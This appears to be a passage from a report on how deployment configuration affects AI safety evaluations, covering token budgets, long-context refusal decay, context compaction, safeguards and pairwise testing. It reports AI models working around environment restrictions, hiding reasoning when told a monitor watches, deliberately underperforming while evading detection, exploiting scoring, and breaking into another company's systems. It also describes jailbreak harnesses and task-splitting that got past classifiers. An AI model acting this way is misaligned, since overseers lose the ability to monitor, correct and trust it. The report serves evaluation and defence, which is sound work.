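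A curve can also be flat for reasons outside the model, since a limit on turns, a time-out or a poor method of summarising old context can stop progress while tokens remain. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat weak growth as a property of their test protocol that a different scaffold might overcome. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks. It is also developing ways to forecast the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones.

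Another approach, proposed by the security company Irregular, is to calculate the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At very small budgets almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the additional tokens go to runs that have already failed. Suppose 50 attempts at $10 each produce 5 successes, or $100 per success, and 50 attempts at $20 each produce 8, or $125 per success. An evaluator who stopped at $10 per attempt would report a success rate of 10%, even though the same model reaches 16% at $20. Cost per success is a sensible guide to what an attacker with little money would do. It is less suitable for ruling out an attack by a government, which would willingly pay $125 per success.

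With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 at most. A test suite costs more because it needs many tasks and several repeats of each. As tokens get cheaper, larger budgets become common, so a test budget that was once sufficient can become too small even if the model hasn't changed.

### Refusals and rules in a long context

The inference budget mainly affects what a model can do. A long context can also change how it behaves, because the request or the rules become a small part of what the model reads. In 2024, Anthropic reported that filling a long context with many examples of compliance with harmful requests could weaken a model's refusals. More recent experiments have tested the effect of length without this kind of attack.

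In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) placed 100 openly harmful requests in contexts of different lengths and tested 15 models. With no added text, every model responded safely to every request. The average rate of safe responses was 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. Most of the decline came from a few models, above all Gemini 3 Flash, which fell to 72% and then 55%. Models refused much less reliably when they had to piece the harmful aim together from scattered text. Additional reasoning narrowed this gap but did not close it.

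Agents behaved less predictably in longer contexts. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on harmful tasks that required several tool calls, adding up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 random tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half the starting rate according to its results section. GPT-5 refused most tasks throughout.

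Both models also got worse at harmless tasks over the same range, so neither change reflects safety alone. GPT-4.1-nano's success rate on these tasks fell by half, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Grok 4 Fast did little harm at 200,000 tokens because it could do little at all, like the ClawsBench agents without skills and rules. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the additional refusals.

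The effect can start at much shorter lengths when the rule is an operator's instruction rather than part of the model's safety training. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in 4,416 trials of a scripted debugging job. A policy file told the model to include certain items in every response, such as an incident number, and to avoid others, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and in 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number every time, so an operator who checked only for that would have missed the decline.

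Two other models with detailed data showed a similar pattern, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule. Across the trials, failures increased with the number of tokens in the context, and the number of turns made no measurable difference once Gamage accounted for tokens. The rules concerned formatting, so nobody knows whether compliance with a ban on revealing passwords would decline at the same rate.

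Safety classifiers can also miss unsafe text when the input is long. In *LongGuard* (2026), they caught 76% of unsafe texts of about 250 tokens, but only 25% when harmless filler extended the input to 32,000 tokens. When the unsafe passage was repeated to fill the same length, detection fell only from about 85% to 68%, so most of the loss comes from dilution, not length itself. For Heron, a classifier that works well on chat messages might miss the same passage in a folder of source files.

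### The advertised window and the tested length

A model's behaviour can break down long before its advertised context window is full. In an experiment by Hadeliya and colleagues, Grok 4 Fast's performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, although its advertised window was 2 million. GPT-4.1-nano, which accepted 1 million tokens, had deteriorated badly by 200,000.

The safety experiments used contexts much shorter than most advertised windows. Gamage tested up to about 35,000 tokens, Fu and colleagues up to 64,000, and Hadeliya and colleagues up to 200,000, or 800,000 for GPT-4.1-nano alone. Heron's programming interface accepts 500,000 tokens. If its developer tested refusals at 64,000, the result covers about an eighth of the range that customers can use, and the sharp drop in Grok 4 Fast is a reason not to assume the result holds for longer contexts. The type and position of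 the text also matter. Random tokens hurt GPT-4.1-nano more than ordinary prose did, and padding did more damage after the task description than before it.

### What a summary leaves out

Long runs often produce more text than the context window can hold. Many scaffolds then use compaction, in which a model summarises the work so far and continues from the summary. This shortens the context and so removes the dilution described above, but the model also loses any rule that the summary omits.

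Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, used seven models to test whether compacting an agent's context leads it to break rules. Each agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, did some harmless work, and was then asked to do something that would break the rule. With the full history in context, no agent broke the rule. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of trials. When the rule was restored to the context after compaction, violations returned to zero.

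Compaction raised violations of organisation-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of common safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's personal data, by only 6. Rules could be lost if they were in a user's instruction, but not if they were in a system message that the scaffold preserved. Chen used very short summaries, and violations rose as the summaries got shorter, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for commercial agents. It is still fairly clear that the violations came from summaries omitting the rules. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) likewise found no violations with the full context or with summaries that kept the rules, and 87% with summaries that left them out.

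*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries still lost rules on longer and more realistic tasks. One of its benchmarks asks an agent to rebuild a program and forbids three kinds of cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

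Task scores barely reflected this loss. For the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to compare, scores were nearly the same whether the scaffold summarised the context at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. Agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the deleted context. Evaluators who choose a compaction method by task scores could therefore pick one that discards the customer's prohibitions.

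In AISI's large-budget tests, McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens. This suits a capability test because it lets the agent keep working. A propensity test of Heron's coding agent would need to use the product's own compaction settings and run long enough to trigger compaction. In a ten-minute test that never fills the window, every rule would stay in the agent's context.

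### From a rate per step to a rate per run

Even if a model's behaviour never changed during a run, a longer run would give it more chances to do something harmful. If the chance of a bad action is *p* at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1%, this gives about 1% over 10 steps and 63% over 1,000.

Short tests provide little evidence about such a rate. Suppose Heron's developer observes 100 runs of ten steps each and sees no bad action. By the approximation used earlier for the chat assistant, 1,000 clean steps are still consistent with a true rate as high as 0.3% per step. At that rate, 95% of 1,000-step runs would contain at least one bad action. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of 1,000-step runs contain one, the developer would need about 300 clean runs of that length.

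Testing at full length also avoids the assumption of independence, which can fail in either direction. The table compares three invented patterns.

| Pattern of bad actions | Chance of at least one in 10 steps | Chance of at least one in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% at every step | 1.0% | 63% |
| 10% at every step, but only in one run out of 100 | 0.65% | 1.0% |
| None in the first 100 steps, then 0.5% at every step | 0% | 99% |

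The second pattern has the same average rate per step as the first. It could arise if bad actions had a rare trigger, such as a particular kind of file. Most runs would never contain the trigger, and making them longer would add almost no risk. In the third pattern, ten-step tests would never find the problem, however many were run. This pattern could arise if the agent turned to forbidden methods only after the permitted ones had failed, or if it lost a rule when its context was first compacted.

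Some experiments suggest that the rate of unsafe responses rises during a run. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) with two opening prompts. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful aim. Depending on the model and prompt, 85–100% of responses were safe at the first reply, 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the fifty-first. If replies were independent and the rate of unsafe responses were constant, the share of safe responses would have stayed the same.

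As the conversations went on, a classifier labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe while the model's replies continued to get worse, so the user was not simply becoming more aggressive. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model's earlier concessions remain in its context and make later ones more likely. But a message labelled safe may still pursue the harmful aim indirectly. The results come from two prompts, one classifier and a user who never gives up, so they show how far safety can fall under pressure rather than how it changes in ordinary conversations. The context also grew longer as the conversation did, so it is impossible to tell which caused the decline.

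Agents can continue a bad pattern of behavior that another agent started. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents managing a simulated hedge fund usually kept to their assigned goal, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they received the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued the drift. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study, links goal drift to a growing tendency to imitate patterns in the context as the context gets longer. A test of Heron that starts from a clean history may therefore miss behavior that appears when the agent takes over someone else's unfinished work.

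### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model designed to work on its own for very long periods behaved in ways that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The behavior appeared during limited, monitored use by some of the company's staff. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their working environment, but the new model often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. In one case, finding a way around the restriction took about an hour, so a test that ended after ten minutes would have recorded no violation.

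Checks on individual actions also missed harmful sequences of innocent-looking steps. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It had found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, so it trained the model to retain them. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones low-severity. It then restored limited access.

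The account comes from the developer and gives no rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how often runs of a given length went wrong. It also does not isolate the effect of length, because the model was new and its persistence came from its training as well as from the time it had. An older model given as much time might only have made more failed attempts. Either way, evaluators need to test the new model over runs as long as those it will have in use. By September 2026, OpenAI was monitoring full runs of its GPT-6 Astra model and similar models internally, and it had introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff begin to use it.

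## Safeguards, system prompts and modified weights

Heron's developer has to decide which safeguards to leave on before testing the model. Turning them all off lets the test measure underlying capability, meaning what someone could do with Heron if nothing blocked them. If the safeguards are set as customers will have them, the test measures residual risk, the harm that people could still cause through the product. Comparing the two results shows how much protection the safeguards provide.

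That difference depends on who is trying to get past the safeguards. Suppose staff simply ask Heron for help with 100 network attacks, and it completes 30 without safeguards and none with them. Specialists then spend fifty hours looking for ways around the safeguards and get 6 attacks to work. The safeguards therefore prevent 30 attacks when users simply ask for help but only 24 when the specialists try to get past them, and a team with more time might get more attacks to work.

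A developer can switch off a classifier or delete a system prompt, but removing refusal training takes a different set of weights. Developers call a version trained without refusals "helpful-only". *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that developers may train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time. In that case, no earlier version without refusals exists, so the developer has to make one for the tests.

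### When refusals hide ability

Evaluators who have no helpful-only version can try to correct for refusals, as OpenAI did in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing report released with the model. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats, Astra scored 63%, well below the expert baseline of 80%. But it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%.

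SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, excludes refused questions instead, which would give a score of about 86% on OpenAI's figures. Astra's raw score is below the experts', but its score is above theirs with either correction. OpenAI's method gives an upper bound for this test because the model may not have known the answers it withheld.

Testing a helpful-only version avoids the guesswork, but that version doesn't always score higher. On a test of predicting how small changes affect a protein, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test about how coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored higher, at 0.45 to Astra's 0.42. Gaps this small could come from chance or from other differences in training. An evaluator who wants the highest estimate has to test both versions.

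### The case for reporting both results

FAR.AI argues that developers should report results both with and without safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be highly capable, and its refusals may fail under attack. If a model lacks dangerous knowledge, it may do little harm even when it complies with such requests. FAR.AI draws a different conclusion from each combination of the two results.

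| Result without safeguards | Result with safeguards | FAR.AI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Refuses reliably | Probably safe as a service or as open weights |
| No dangerous capability found | Often complies | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous capability | Refuses reliably | May be safe as a restricted service, if the developer protects the weights |
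| Dangerous capability | Often complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

The conclusion in the first row depends on how thorough the elicitation was.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's summary of its paper, describes a small demonstration with four models. FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated the models' knowledge with chemistry questions too innocuous to trigger refusals. It then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the innocuous questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%, a difference that the knowledge test alone would not have shown. FAR.AI chose its pass marks arbitrarily, so the exercise demonstrates the method and is not a safety assessment of the models.

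FAR.AI also reviewed what developers had published by early 2025. OpenAI's report on o1 was the best example, with results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models for dangerous capabilities but did not define the term or report results with safeguards. Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, although customers could fine-tune that model on any data they chose. Meta gave one sentence on chemical, biological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1. In its separate hacking tests, models it described as having no guardrails still refused some requests. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation, and Alibaba published only a basic one. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards, perhaps because developers gave them no other versions.

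At least two of these developers now disclose much more. For Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. In one of the safeguarded configurations, Astra refused 83% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95% of the harmless ones.

### One set of weights, several levels of access

Developers increasingly offer the same weights with different safeguards to different customers. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that both used the same underlying model. Anthropic did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

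Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September pair, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, states which model each test used. Anthropic measured hacking ability on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. In one test, the model turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 trials. Anthropic published no such scores for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's classifiers consistently flagged the requests in every hacking test, and on most interfaces the model passes flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is no more useful than Opus 4.8 for these tasks.

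This conclusion holds only as long as the classifiers recognise the request, so Anthropic also had outsiders attack the classifiers. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, but they never got a complete working attack from it alone. In ten sessions they got partial help by splitting the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. In four of those sessions, they completed an attack using a second, less capable model as well. A test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed this route. Anthropic predicts, but has not measured, that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 added little.

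OpenAI's Astra has several levels of access. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the general version will review and patch code but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a small program that proves a security flaw can be used in an attack). Vetted security workers can apply for a setting called Daybreak Blue. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, the company enables a stricter setting that refuses most requests with both defensive and offensive uses.

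| Task | Astra, default access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Simulated attacks for security testing | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate, broader set of advanced hacking tasks. This level of access therefore differs from having no safeguards, and testing one cannot replace testing the other.

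Safeguards can also differ between customers at the same level. OpenAI monitors Astra for actions that the user did not authorise, and the monitor can usually pause a conversation. On one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, the monitor cannot link certain requests into a single run, so it can send an alert but cannot pause the run. OpenAI doesn't use the monitor on another interface, which does not let the model reason and use tools at the same time.

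Evaluators therefore need to know who can reach the weights, and under what conditions.

| Who uses the weights | What they can reach | What evaluators need to test |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The model with full safeguards | Whether determined users can get past the safeguards, including by splitting tasks or using a second model |
| Accounts considered higher-risk | Stricter refusals | Whether the stricter setting works, and whether users can escape it by opening a new account |
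| Vetted specialists | Relaxed safeguards in their own field | Capability in the relaxed state, whether the remaining blocks hold, and what someone could do with a stolen account |
| Customers of a product built on the less restricted version | The product's own functions | Whether a user can steer the product into other work |
| The developer's staff and automated systems | Often a version with fewer safeguards | What the model tends to do on long runs, and whether the working environment contains it |

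The fourth row matters for Anthropic because Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a tool that searches a customer's code for flaws and suggests fixes. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use the tool, but direct access to Mythos 5.1 requires vetting.

### How far a system prompt moves the results

Anthropic also measured the effect of the system prompt used on its chat website, claude.ai. It sent several models harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, first without a system prompt and then on claude.ai with the site's prompt, and counted the responses that did not help with the harm. Both tests of Fable 5.1 left out the classifiers and other protections used when the model is deployed.

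| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |

The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's harmful responses from 5.3% to 0.5%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose only from zero to 0.34%. The prompt also moved Fable 5.1 from worst of the four models to practically tied for best, leaving Opus 5 last. A company that compared the models on claude.ai and then built its own product without a system prompt could easily choose the wrong one.

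Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the responses it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but included practical detail. The change in rates is therefore more informative than the absolute rates. The figures also cover only a prompt that the developer wrote to make the model safer, so they don't show how much less safe a customer's prompt could make it.

OpenAI has tested some less helpful instructions on Astra. In one experiment, it told the model to attack a decoy system and measured how often a monitor that reads only the model's written reasoning caught the successful attacks. The monitor caught all of them. OpenAI then added a message saying that such a monitor was watching, which is the kind of message a customer's software could send. The monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, because the model wrote down much less of its reasoning, although nobody had told it to hide anything.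 A second monitor, which could also see the model's actions, still caught every attack.

Instructions can lower capability scores too. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed the same fall. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning detected fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's.

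These experiments show what Astra can do when instructed, not what it does unprompted, but they are still a reason to record the exact system prompt with every result. Customers write their own system prompts when they use Heron's API, so the developer would have to test it with no system prompt, with typical customer prompts, and with prompts written to weaken the model's refusals.

### When users can change the weights

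The developer controls the weights in every configuration discussed so far. Customers who fine-tune a model through the developer's service change its weights, though the developer can still inspect the training data and withdraw access. FAR.AI cites research in which attackers easily got past such inspections. Even harmless fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in ways the customer did not intend.

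An open release removes the remaining controls, because anyone can download the weights, train away the refusals and run the model without a classifier, and the developer cannot recall the weights. The range of configurations then includes everything a capable user could make from the weights, and testing the released version covers only one of them. A developer would have to estimate what its most capable likely attacker could build, and the EU Code of Practice requires developers to match the elicitation of such attackers.

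OpenAI attempted such an estimate in 2025, before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) took the role of an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. They made versions of the larger model that no longer refused, then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. OpenAI released none of these modified models.

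The study compared them with o3, then OpenAI's most capable reasoning model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The comparison with o3 addressed absolute risk. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The comparison with the open models addressed marginal risk, or how much a release would add to what attackers could already download.

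In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests and about level with it on SecureBio's. In hacking, no version of gpt-oss beat o3. The modified version was generally more capable in biology than existing open models, but on most tests at least one of those models scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase attackers' biological capabilities without significantly advancing the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that the modified model did not reach High in either field.

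Modification raised scores much more in biology than in hacking. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the human expert baseline. In the hacking tests, the released model had never refused, and further training improved it only slightly. A developer who tested only the released weights would have underestimated the worst case slightly in hacking and severely in biology.

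The study used limited training data and simple scaffolds, so a better-equipped attacker might get more from the weights than it did. It also overstates the additional risk from gpt-oss, because the team did not modify the rival open models in the same way. The team worked from a near-final checkpoint, so its figures are themselves evidence from a similar model. The team also warns that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps, each of which seems harmless compared with the one before.

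The study's methods would need updating for a release in 2026. Its new test of laboratory troubleshooting, for example, no longer separates the best models well. Astra scored 48% on it before any correction for refusals, above the expert threshold of 36%, and OpenAI is considering retiring the test. A developer also couldn't use Astra as a ceiling in place of o3, which was useful in that role because it was below High. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and as Critical, the level above High, in hacking, so an open model could score below Astra and still be dangerous.

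### Does testing without safeguards overstate the risk?

For a model that stays on the developer's servers, there is a good case for testing with its safeguards active. A customer with default access to Astra gets a proof-of-concept exploit on 2.4% of tasks, so the 92% rate under Daybreak Blue is a poor guide to what that customer can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests in a simulated environment, but notes that this figure does not describe normal use because the usual safeguards against hacking were not active. Overestimating the risk can also make safeguards too restrictive. Anthropic set a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of its hacking ability, and as a result its classifiers block some legitimate work.

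FAR.AI replies that attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, that fine-tuning services can expose abilities the safeguards were hiding, and that an intruder or insider who steals the weights can run the model without its classifiers. OpenAI's tests before Astra's release support the first point. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but OpenAI's own automated search found new ones that produced help with developing exploits. OpenAI says it has added protections against them. A finding of low residual risk therefore applies only to the attacks that testers tried, and it can quickly become outdated.

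A developer can also change the safeguards deliberately. Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code for any user, which Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 did not allow. A change like this makes earlier safeguard results out of date, but capability results remain valid as long as the weights stay the same.

The objection is right that a result without safeguards is a poor estimate of what an ordinary customer can do, and a developer who publishes only that result will mislead people. It is a much weaker reason to skip the test, even for a closed service, because developers themselves use models without the full set of safeguards. For example, agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes that its production safeguards would have prevented this, which implies that they were not fully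 in force.

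## Choosing which configurations to test

Heron's developer cannot test every configuration. Suppose it considers only five settings: four sets of tools, four token budgets, three ways of handling old context, three places for the customer's rules, and three levels of classifier. That makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations, without varying the scaffold or the wording of the system prompt. At 60 runs per configuration and $10 per run, roughly what AISI paid for its large-budget runs, testing a single task would cost about $260,000.

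### The worst case as a maximum

Write *r*(*M*, *c*) for the risk of model *M* in configuration *c*, for example the probability that a run ends in a break-in to a practice network. If *C* is the set of all configurations in range, the worst-case risk is

*W*(*M*) = max *r*(*M*, *c*) over every *c* in *C*.

Evaluators test a smaller set *T*, and the highest risk in *T* is a lower bound on *W*(*M*). Adding configurations to *T* can raise this bound, but it becomes an upper bound only when *T* includes all of *C*. Even the lower bound is an estimate, because each *r* comes from a limited number of runs. The highest of 16 noisy results is probably high partly by chance, so evaluators should repeat the worst configuration with fresh runs before they report its rate.

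An upper bound on risk requires an assumption about the untested configurations. The developer could assume that adding tools, raising the budget or removing classifiers never lowers the risk. It could then test Heron with every tool, the largest budget and no classifiers, in only the nine combinations of context handling and rule placement. The highest of those nine risks would bound the risk of all 432 configurations. This assumption can fail even for capability. An agent can ignore a tool it doesn't need and stop before its budget runs out, but agents don't always use their options well. Grok 4 Fast lost most of its ability in a long context, and Claude Opus 4.7 did better in a scaffold without a full web browser.

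The premise is even weaker for propensity. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that unexpected tool failures often cause misalignment. An agent with a broken tool may therefore behave worse than one with a working tool or no tool at all.

The developer could also assume that settings do not interact, so each option adds a fixed amount to the risk whatever the other settings are. It could then start from one configuration, change one setting at a time, and add up the worst effects, which would take only 13 configurations. But several experiments have found interactions. Li and colleagues found that either skills or safety rules raised task success in two models, but using both together added little more. Chen found that compaction removed rules from a user's instruction but not from a protected system message. OpenAI's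 *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 performs better in simulated network attacks when the scaffold uses compaction to preserve relevant context as the run gets longer, so the value of compaction depends on run length.

The developer could instead add a safety margin to the highest result and assume that this covers the untested configurations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a margin that accounts for under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments, but it sets no number. Past results suggest that the margin may have to be large. OpenAI cites an AISI test in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at 100 million. A 20% margin added to the 10-million-token result would have been far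 too small. Developers also can't use results from different token budgets to estimate how much a broken tool or an unusual system prompt might change the result.

None of these premises holds in general. The best supported one is that a larger budget raises capability, provided the scaffold manages the context well. Evaluators can therefore often test only the largest budget they can run, but they have to search over the other settings.

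### Covering every pair of settings

Pairwise testing, a standard method in software engineering, greatly reduces the number of configurations that search has to test. It uses a set of configurations in which every pair of options from different settings appears at least once. Heron's five settings have 115 such pairs, and the following 16 configurations contain them all. No smaller set could contain them all, because the tools and budgets alone make 16 pairs and each configuration includes only one of those.

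| | Tools | Tokens per task | Old context | Customer's rules | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 100,000 | Kept | System prompt | Inputs and outputs |
| 2 | None | 1 million | Tool output deleted | Restated every step | None |
| 3 | None | 10 million | Summarised | System prompt | Inputs |
| 4 | None | 50 million | Kept | User's message | None |
| 5 | Search | 100,000 | Tool output deleted | User's message | Inputs |
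| 6 | Search | 1 million | Kept | System prompt | None |
| 7 | Search | 10 million | Kept | Restated every step | Inputs and outputs |
| 8 | Search | 50 million | Summarised | System prompt | None |
| 9 | Command line | 100,000 | Summarised | Restated every step | None |
| 10 | Command line | 1 million | Kept | System prompt | Inputs |
| 11 | Command line | 10 million | Kept | User's message | Inputs and outputs |
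| 12 | Command line | 50 million | Tool output deleted | System prompt | Inputs and outputs |
| 13 | Both | 100,000 | Kept | System prompt | None |
| 14 | Both | 1 million | Summarised | User's message | Inputs and outputs |
| 15 | Both | 10 million | Tool output deleted | System prompt | None |
| 16 | Both | 50 million | Kept | Restated every step | Inputs |

Suppose Heron can run attack commands whenever it has a command line and no classifier checks its outputs. Five of the 16 configurations meet both conditions, so the developer has five chances to notice the failure. A failure that depends on a single option, such as having no classifier, would also appear in several configurations.

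Suppose Heron breaks a customer's rule only if the rule is in the user's first message, the scaffold summarises old context, and the run is long enough to trigger a summary. Suppose also that the context takes more than 10 million tokens to fill, so only runs with the 50-million budget are long enough. Configuration 8 is long and summarises, but its rule is in the system prompt, where summarising does not affect it. Configuration 14 summarises and has the rule in the user's message, but it ends before the first summary. Configuration 4 is long and has the rule in the user's message, but it keeps the full history. The table covers every pair of these conditions but never all three together, so none of the 16 configurations shows the failure.

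A different set of 16 configurations might have caught this failure but would have missed others. The five settings allow 387 combinations of three, and 16 configurations can cover at most 160 of them. Covering every combination of three takes at least 48 configurations, and every combination of four at least 144.

Whether testing all pairs of conditions is enough depends on how many conditions must combine to cause real failures. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. No failure needed more than six conditions. Testing all pairs would have caught 97% of the flaws in 109 recalled medical devices. In planning software for a NASA spacecraft, testing all pairs caught over 80% of two kinds of planning error but only about half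 of the engine and interface bugs. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six conditions.

These counts come from conventional software, and Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well where failures depend on sequences of events. This warning may apply to agents, because their runs are long sequences of events. System prompts also vary too much to list every possible value, so evaluators have to group them and assume that one example represents its group. Language models also behave partly at random. If a configuration fails in 5% of runs, evaluators need about 60 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

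Researchers have nevertheless begun to use such methods on language models. *STELLAR* (2026) tests applications where covering every combination of features would be infeasible, and one of its baselines uses combinations of four features. In *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), raising the number of test cases from 10 to 100 revealed more unsafe patterns of tool use, though each increase revealed less than the one before.

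Pairwise testing treats all options as equally worth testing. Evaluators usually know that some deserve more testing than others, and they can use this knowledge in several ways.

| Way of selecting | Where the configurations come from | What it can support | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest credible elicitation | The best setup that evaluators can build | A claim about capability | What the model does when nobody pushes it |
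| Matching attackers and expected use | Threat scenarios and planned products | A claim about a particular misuse or product | Uses that nobody foresaw |
| Sampling from real use | Records of an earlier model | A failure rate in ordinary use | New products and very rare failures |
| Extrapolating to rare behaviour | The worst results in a smaller sample | A forecast for many more requests of the same kind | Requests unlike the sample |

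### Strongest credible elicitation

OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators bases the choice of configuration on the claim being tested. To show what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. To compare two models, they should use the same tasks, scoring, budget and scaffold (or set of scaffolds) for both. To show that safeguards work, they should test the strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of attacker.

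OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline in its Codex harness rather than only through a bare interface. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, it wants them to report the result as a lower bound.

An attacker's scaffold can matter as much as the scaffold the model runs in. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a jailbreak that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex to build a harness that inserted the jailbreak into each request and preserved it from turn to turn. A test with single prompts could have missed how well the attack worked over many turns.

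The word "credible" also limits how strong a test should be, because giving attackers an unrealistic budget can overstate the risk. Heavy elicitation can also produce false successes. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting the scoring, and excluding them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

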